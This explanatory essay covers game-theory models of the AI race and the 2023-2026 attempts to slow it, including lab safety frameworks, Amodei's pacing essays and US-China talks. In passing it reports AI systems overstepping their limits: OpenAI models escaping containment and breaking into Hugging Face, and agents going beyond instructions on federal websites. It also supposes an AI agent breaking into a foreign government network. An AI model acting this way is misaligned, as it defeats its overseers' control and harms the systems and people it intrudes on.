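The bad equilibrium remains even when the risk is higher, because a developer with a fast rival cannot prevent the catastrophe by being careful and only gives up its chance of the prize. Being careful is the better choice if the chance that the rival will be careful is above (1 − *r*)/3*r*. This threshold falls from 78 per cent when *r* is 0.3 to 50 per cent when it is 0.4 and 22 per cent when it is 0.6.

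Developers who disagree about the risk therefore disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose A estimates the risk at 0.1, B estimates it at 0.4, and each knows the other's estimate. A will go fast whatever B does. B would prefer that both take care but can foresee A's choice, so it goes fast as well, expecting to lose 1 point instead of 4. Evidence about the risk might change A's mind, but assurances about B's intentions would not.

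### *Racing to the Precipice*

In the example, developers can only be careful or fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets them choose any level of safety in between. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published the report, which became a starting point for many later models.

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind whose AI succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks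 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, in which case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is μ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

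If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team must choose *s* − Δ to overtake it. Its expected utility would then be *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worth the risk if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*. When enmity *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster to stay in front.

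In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take greater risks. The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
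| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely in this model when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they have more information about capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks if the two best teams are close in capability.

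These patterns have exceptions. If μ and *e* are both 0.5, so that cutting corners counts for a lot and enmity is moderate, the risk with two teams is lower when capabilities are public (67 per cent) than when each team knows only its own (78 per cent). If μ is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is lower with five teams (1.3 per cent) than with two (3 per cent).

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that groups merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that they sometimes keep their capabilities secret. They recognised that secrecy could damage the trust that an agreement needs. Their case for secrecy assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, and that each team chooses its safety level once, without being able to respond to the others. Later researchers dropped both assumptions.

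### Luck, laggards and better safety methods

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the 2013 model. Its "decisiveness" parameter measures how reliably the better performer wins. If one state's score is 0.5 higher than the other's, it wins 62 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99 per cent of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

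Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners when chance may decide the outcome. It also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. In one of the paper's examples, with high enmity, public information is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and private information is safer above it. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, so the 2013 warning about too much information holds in this example only if such a lead gives a better chance than that.

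Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries kept publishing their results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States spent heavily to build a bomb quickly. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased the pressure whatever the estimates were.

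In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, the race becomes riskier, because a state's own caution then does less to prevent a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which the laggard can also be the main source of danger. States learn over time and can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard has little hope of winning, it holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners while behind and becomes more careful once it catches up.

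*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that laggards are reckless. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so attitudes to risk alone did not explain what they did. The experiment used a simple game, and its results may not apply to governments and companies, which have advisers, rules and much more to lose.

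Better safety methods can also make catastrophe more likely, as the two-developer example shows. Suppose that fast development carries a risk of 0.3 and both developers are careful because each expects the other to be. A new method then reduces the risk to 0.2. Going fast alone used to be worth 4 points, less than the 5 from mutual care, but is now worth 6. Both go fast, each expects 2 points, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 20 per cent. A method that reduced the risk to 0.01 would also start a race, but a much less dangerous one.

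Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of risk compensation in their model, and GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore when a breakthrough in safety would fail to make deployed AI safer. The effect occurs only if developers were holding back before the breakthrough. If both developers were already going fast at a risk of 0.3, the new method would reduce that risk by a third. Risk compensation is therefore a weak argument against safety research for anyone who thinks the race has already begun.

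### Developers that can watch each other and stop

Real developers make decisions throughout a race rather than choosing a speed once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Developing more advanced technology carries a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe.

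A firm weighs how fast its profits would grow if it kept working against the chance of disaster. If another month of work would raise its profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster, it continues even if its rival has stopped. If the risk is 4 per cent, it wants to stop as long as its rival does too. The game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt, as in the two-developer example, but here the change happens during the race, as the technology becomes more dangerous.

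If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the two rates are equal. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too, so neither has to promise to stop. In the two-developer example, by contrast, mutual racing is always an equilibrium because neither developer can see the other's choice before making its own.

The good result no longer holds if a firm may take a long time to learn that its rival has stopped. There are then equilibria in which both firms continue until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race endlessly, and slightly faster detection can do harm because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

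Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let the firms pause and resume. Safety research, which the firms do not control, advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is beyond what safety research can handle. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms advance at top speed, and *g* is one half. If the firms slow down to match safety research, they lose half of that growth, so they are jointly better off slowing down if racing would carry an effective risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year.

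Each firm might still want to pull ahead. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing can be an equilibrium when the risk is low. Either can be at intermediate risk, and only pacing can be at high risk. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms sacrifice less by waiting, which is the opposite of risk compensation. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a time before release, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

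These results concern different facts from the 2013 warning about information, so they don't reverse it. Armstrong and colleagues asked what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are. In the newer models, it helps for firms to see quickly whether a rival has stopped. An inspection might reveal both, so its effect would depend on how close the race was and how far the two sides could respond.

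The newer models assume, optimistically, that safety research makes progress however recklessly the firms behave, whereas a team in the 2013 model has to give up speed to gain safety. The newer models also assume, pessimistically, that firms care only about their profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would stop sooner.

Both models have only two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. That agrees with most of the 2013 results on the number of teams. The 2026 paper separates the incentive to race into impatience, the contest for the prize and the harm each developer's risk does to the others. These parts need different remedies, since sharing the prize would weaken the contest but would not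 make anyone more patient.

It is hard to tell which game real developers think they are in. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. Players in either a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma would say that, but only those in a Stag Hunt would keep their word once the others had stopped.

### The case for restraint between Washington and Beijing

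In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the two-developer example, this is true if the risk is above 0.25 and each government expects the other to hold back. If the risk is lower, the governments would also need some penalty for cheating.

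Supporters of racing to build AGI often assume that countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the supporters' view as a payoff table in *Against racing to AGI* and then dispute it. They argue that racing increases several risks, that winning may be worth less than supporters think, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

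If China's choice depends on what the United States does, care can be the better American choice even when the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that the risk is 0.2, and that the United States gets 6 points if it alone goes fast, 5 if both countries are careful, 2 if both go fast and −2 if China alone goes fast. If China would go fast with a probability of 20 per cent when the United States is careful and 90 per cent when it is not, care is worth an average of 3.6 points to the United States and speed 2.4. If China's decision did not depend on American behaviour, speed would be worth more. The argument therefore requires that China can see what the United States is doing and has time to respond.

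Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add up the dangers an AI race poses to the United States. The country might lose the race, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Arms races have always carried the first two dangers, but the third is new and would affect the winner as well as the loser.

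They argue that a race could raise the risk of war. It would encourage governments to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side might overestimate its own strength. And a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon might attack while it still could. It might fear, for example, that a superintelligence would find its missile submarines. Such fears could be dangerous in a crisis even if mistaken.

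In the two-developer example, a risk of war has the same effect as a risk of accident. If fast development has a 0.2 chance of causing an accident and a further 0.1 chance of causing an equally harmful war, the total risk is 0.3 and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. Rendall and colleagues explain why the total may be higher than the technical risk alone, but they do not put numbers on the three dangers, so they do not show that it exceeds any particular threshold.

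They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should work on safety, alone and with others, instead of provoking a race. How much a leader can do alone depends on how long its lead is. The economist Li Gan examined this in two papers, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, leading developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe on the way is 75 per cent.

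Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asked whether a regulator could promise both to keep the risk near 1 per cent a month and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival could not catch up. By the end of the scenario, the danger without further safety research would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. That would take about 17 months if the laboratory devoted all its compute to safety. The laboratory has 30 months in all, so the regulator could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

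A laboratory could keep both promises by doing the safety research first. Compute in the scenario quadruples every year, so a laboratory that started development a year late could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use much of the rest for more safety research. Even if that research were only just productive enough for this plan, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

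Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the 75 per cent is one group's judgement. The model also represents the rival only as the 12-month deadline, so the rival cannot speed up, slow down or negotiate.

The other paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models the rival as a second country that starts six months behind and learns from the leader. If the leader halted, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. In the model, some national safety rules lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the total risk to the world, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a less careful rival draw level when AI is most dangerous. A joint pause benefits both countries, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium. The pause becomes harder to keep over time because computing power continues to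 grow. After two years, a secret programme would need less than six months to catch up, down from 12, so each country would have less time to respond to cheating.

### The case for racing

The main argument against restraint is that the winner's advantage might last. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, sets out this argument before rejecting it. On this view, the first country to build AI smarter than people would dominate the world, possibly forever, and the loser might be destroyed in a one-sided war. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) also starts from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful, which Dodge and Hochberg see as the reason the United States and China are investing so much in AI.

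The two-developer example leaves out this fear because the loser gets 0. If the loser got −10 points, the same as in a catastrophe, mutual care would be worth 0 on average and the game would become a Stag Hunt at a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.4 could then reasonably favour racing. Other assumptions also change the threshold.

| Assumption | Risk above which mutual care is stable |
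|---|---|
| **Original example** | 0.25 |
| **Losing to the rival costs 10** | 0.50 |
| **Mutual care delays the benefits, at a cost of 2 to each side** | 0.35 |
| **A catastrophe costs 90 instead of 10** | 0.05 |
| **Both sides end up with half the prize, whoever wins** | 0 |

The last row describes a race in which the loser can quickly copy the winner. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect spying to make any lead short-lived. They also note that James Fearon, whose bargaining model helped to explain delays in arms talks, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear deterrent. If these analysts are right, a government that races takes a large risk for little gain. The case for racing therefore depends on AI being powerful enough to give the winner lasting control and safe enough that the winner does not lose control of it.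 Both may be true, but much of what would make AI decisive in a war would also make losing control of it dangerous.

Lawfare's article draws the opposite conclusion, that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public, which strengthens the case for a truce but does not make one easier to reach.

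Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Another article in Lawfare argues that AI will speed up science, cure diseases and create great wealth, so giving it up is a "nonstarter" even if that would make war less dangerous. In the example, if the risk is 0.1 and mutual care deprives each side of more than 1.5 points of benefits, both prefer the race and have nothing to negotiate about. Evangelista called this game Deadlock. Rather than recommend racing, the article suggests that the United States could share its best models with China, since software can be copied at almost no cost. Sharing would reduce the fear of losing, though it would not by itself make the models safer.

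Some critics doubt that "race" is the right word. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy, though there may be one in military AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption that whoever first builds something like AGI wins, and links American restrictions on AI technology to the belief that controlling computing hardware can control AI development.

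A model with one prize exaggerates the gain from being first if there is no single finishing line. A company that comes second in the market for AI services can still make money, and a country can benefit from AI that another country invented. But governments act on what they believe, so an American government that wrongly thought China was racing would have reason to go fast. China might then have reason to do the same, as in the Perceptual Dilemma that Plous described.

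Most of these models also give the two sides equal chances of winning, which overstates the prospects for a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Suppose the United States would win 80 per cent of the time if both countries were careful, so that mutual care is worth 8 points to the United States and 2 to China. At a risk of 0.3, going fast alone is worth 4 points to either country, so the United States would want to keep an agreement and China would want to break it. China would keep it only if the risk was above 0.4, or if the United States raised China's chance of winning the prize from 20 per cent to more than 40.

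## Attempts to slow the AI race, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree to one quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had founded a new AI company that same month. No leading developer paused in response. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but this was apparently already its plan, and it was still extending GPT-4.

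### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

Several AI companies wrote safety rules for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that listed the safeguards a model would need at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks over the next eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

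A firm that keeps such a promise while its rivals ignore theirs is like the careful developer with a fast rival, the worst position in the two-developer example. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. The October 2024 version went further and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's share of the added risk would then be small.

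In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more careful than the other developer. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

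Conditional promises can support restraint, as tit-for-tat can, and a firm may promise more if it knows that a careless rival cannot exploit it. But such promises also tie every firm's safeguards to those of the least careful one. Suppose that five firms each keep their safeguards only while the other four do, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of dropping them in a given year for reasons of its own. The chance that all five keep them for the year is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Relaxing safeguards is also a poor way to retaliate. It may reduce the careless rival's lead, but it adds to the danger that the firm had promised to limit.

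In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the original promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead.

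OpenAI began to revise its framework that summer, after its models escaped containment during an internal test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 per cent. A firm that monitors its models this way while its rivals do not has less compute left for research and customers.

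### The calls to pace the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause.

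John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can be enough to change behaviour in a Stag Hunt, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed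 the call the same day. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed shared international standards and common rules for reporting incidents.

OpenAI also stopped training its latest models in late September, for the second time in three months. The first pause had followed the attack on Hugging Face. Before the second, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company had just disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond their instructions on several federal websites. These pauses show that a company can stop by itself after an embarrassing accident. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, without waiting for its rivals to act.

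The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November they called for further controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside the companies. It would also make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to build the next one, and let the government block training or releases that were too dangerous. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

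VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Supporting a rule commits a company to little until the rule exists, so these statements are weak evidence of how any of the companies would behave if its rivals slowed down.

### Capture, advantage and the "Race to the Top"

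Washington's best-known critic of the proposals is David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company does not need permission to slow down alone, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it loses by doing so. If competitors agreed to hold back their products, they might break American antitrust law. A law binding all of them would remove both problems.

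In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The costs of assessments and audits are largely fixed, so a company with one large family of models can absorb them more easily than a firm with many small, customised ones. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, and Amodei's proposals mainly cover frontier companies. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and alter. An exemption broad enough to meet Sacks's objection would leave those models unregulated.

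Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every firm in its current position would benefit the leader most. This gives rivals a reason to dispute the terms even if they agree that everyone should slow down, though it doesn't make the danger less real. Fearon's bargaining model predicts this kind of dispute.

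Amodei has a more optimistic theory of how one firm can influence the others, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

This makes going fast less rewarding. In the two-developer example, when the risk is 0.1, a developer that goes fast alone gets 3 points more than it would if both were careful. If going fast lost it recruits and customers worth more than 3 points to its careful rival, it would do better to be careful too.

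The Race to the Top strategy works best for a company at the front, but staying there speeds up everyone else. Amodei acknowledges this tension. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He calls even Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate". The evidence for the strategy is mostly Amodei's experience of recruitment. It may work for practices that require little sacrifice but fail for those that would make a company lose its place in the race.

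### What a six-week delay achieves

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

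In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and explaining that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later, about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42-day delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

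The number is small mainly because Anthropic continued its other research, which it can do with the models it already has. It is therefore weak evidence about what a company could achieve by stopping everything. It also suggests that a joint agreement to delay pretraining would achieve little if all the companies continued their other research.

Under a waiting period, a company that trained a stronger model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. That estimate is in the last row below, and the other rows are Lifland's estimates.

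| Delay to | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Full automation of AI research** | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| **Automation of nearly all white-collar work** | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| **Superintelligence** | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The delay can be longer than the waiting period because every new model has to wait, and so contributes less to developing the next one. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement does not make them much more reliable. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

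These delays are short compared with what either side thinks safety requires. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. There may be little time to arrange either delay. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027.

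If only one company stopped, it could delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead over its rivals, unless they slowed down too. A company two months ahead could delay it by at most two months, however long it stopped. If all the American companies stopped, the limit would be their lead over China, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months. A two-year delay would therefore require China to slow down too, or something else to hold it back.

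A company may also think that stopping alone would make things worse. In an example from a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post, things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning, the overall chance is 70 per cent if it continues and 60 per cent if it stops. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95 per cent, stopping is the better choice only if it has at least a 29 per cent chance (10/35) of persuading the others to follow. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, and then none of them stops.

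The delay might still matter as a costly signal. It resembles the first step in GRIT because Anthropic announced it publicly, gave dates and urged others to accept similar limits. Outsiders could check Gorbachev's test moratorium with seismographs, but they have no comparable way to see when a company is pretraining a model. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. A company with no interest in restraint could make the same announcement at such a moment. A third reader replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee might expose it.

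Evaluators inside the company could settle the question, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. VandeHei and Allen describe the statements rival companies made the same day but mention no matching delay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that pacing would require the leading laboratories to act together and governments to change the laboratories' incentives and help monitor them.

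### Talks and warnings between Washington and Beijing

The American government has been less interested than the companies in slowing down. In late September 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. If that is his real preference, the game is closer to Deadlock than to a Stag Hunt, at least on the pace of development.

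The United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

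An incident channel could prevent a mistake from becoming a crisis. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese government network, and officials in Beijing think there is a 70 per cent chance that it was an accident. If the United States calls it an accident only after they complain, the message is weak evidence, because an attacker would say the same. A warning sent before they complain is more convincing. If the United States would send one after 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, receiving it should raise their estimate from 70 to 97 per cent. The channel works best if both sides agree in advance what they will report and then report it quickly. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such a rule for nuclear accidents, promising to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

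Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September steps are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding ways for rivals to become more transparent and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan does not consider them arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement.

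The incident channel might qualify as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition, since it could make war less likely. Lonergan's distinction is more useful here because it separates better communication from a slower race. A dialogue and a warning channel could work perfectly while each country developed AI as fast as it could. They are also vaguer than the best Cold War measures of this kind, such as the Stockholm agreement of 1986, which set exact thresholds and included a right to inspect.

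Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where they also joined Putin in the declaration on nuclear war. The next day Bessent announced a further understanding about AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him describing its scope in two ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person's involvement. The second version would leave smaller operations to machines. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, so the new understanding appears to extend that principle to other weapons.

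This comes closer to arms control, because each side would give up something it might want to do. But it would limit how armed forces use AI, not how capable the AI becomes, and Bessent described no means of checking that either side complied. A commander who approves every target within seconds would still count as "involved", even though the machine has in effect made the decision.

### Chip controls

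American chip controls are the strictest limits either government has placed on the other's AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier model.

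| Step | What it asks of the United States | What it asks of China |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | Discuss risks and benefits | The same |
| **Incident channel** | Report serious incidents, which the announcement left undefined | The same |
| **Shenzhen understanding** | Keep people involved in major military operations | The same |
| **Chip restrictions** | Give up some sales | Develop AI with fewer advanced chips |

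Unlike the other steps, the chip restrictions limit a physical input to frontier AI, and the United States can enforce them without China's consent. But they are a way of competing, because China accepted no limit in return for an American one. Bessent also described them that way, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

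Amodei's reason for wanting the controls has more to do with safety. If they lengthen the American lead, American companies can slow down for longer before China catches up. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei therefore supports three bills in Congress to tighten restrictions on China. The plan works only if the companies use the extra time for safety, and Trump described the lead as a reason not to slow down.

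The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Salib argues that China will reject a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and his argument applies to any slowdown in which the controls remain. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to make its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in return for restraint.

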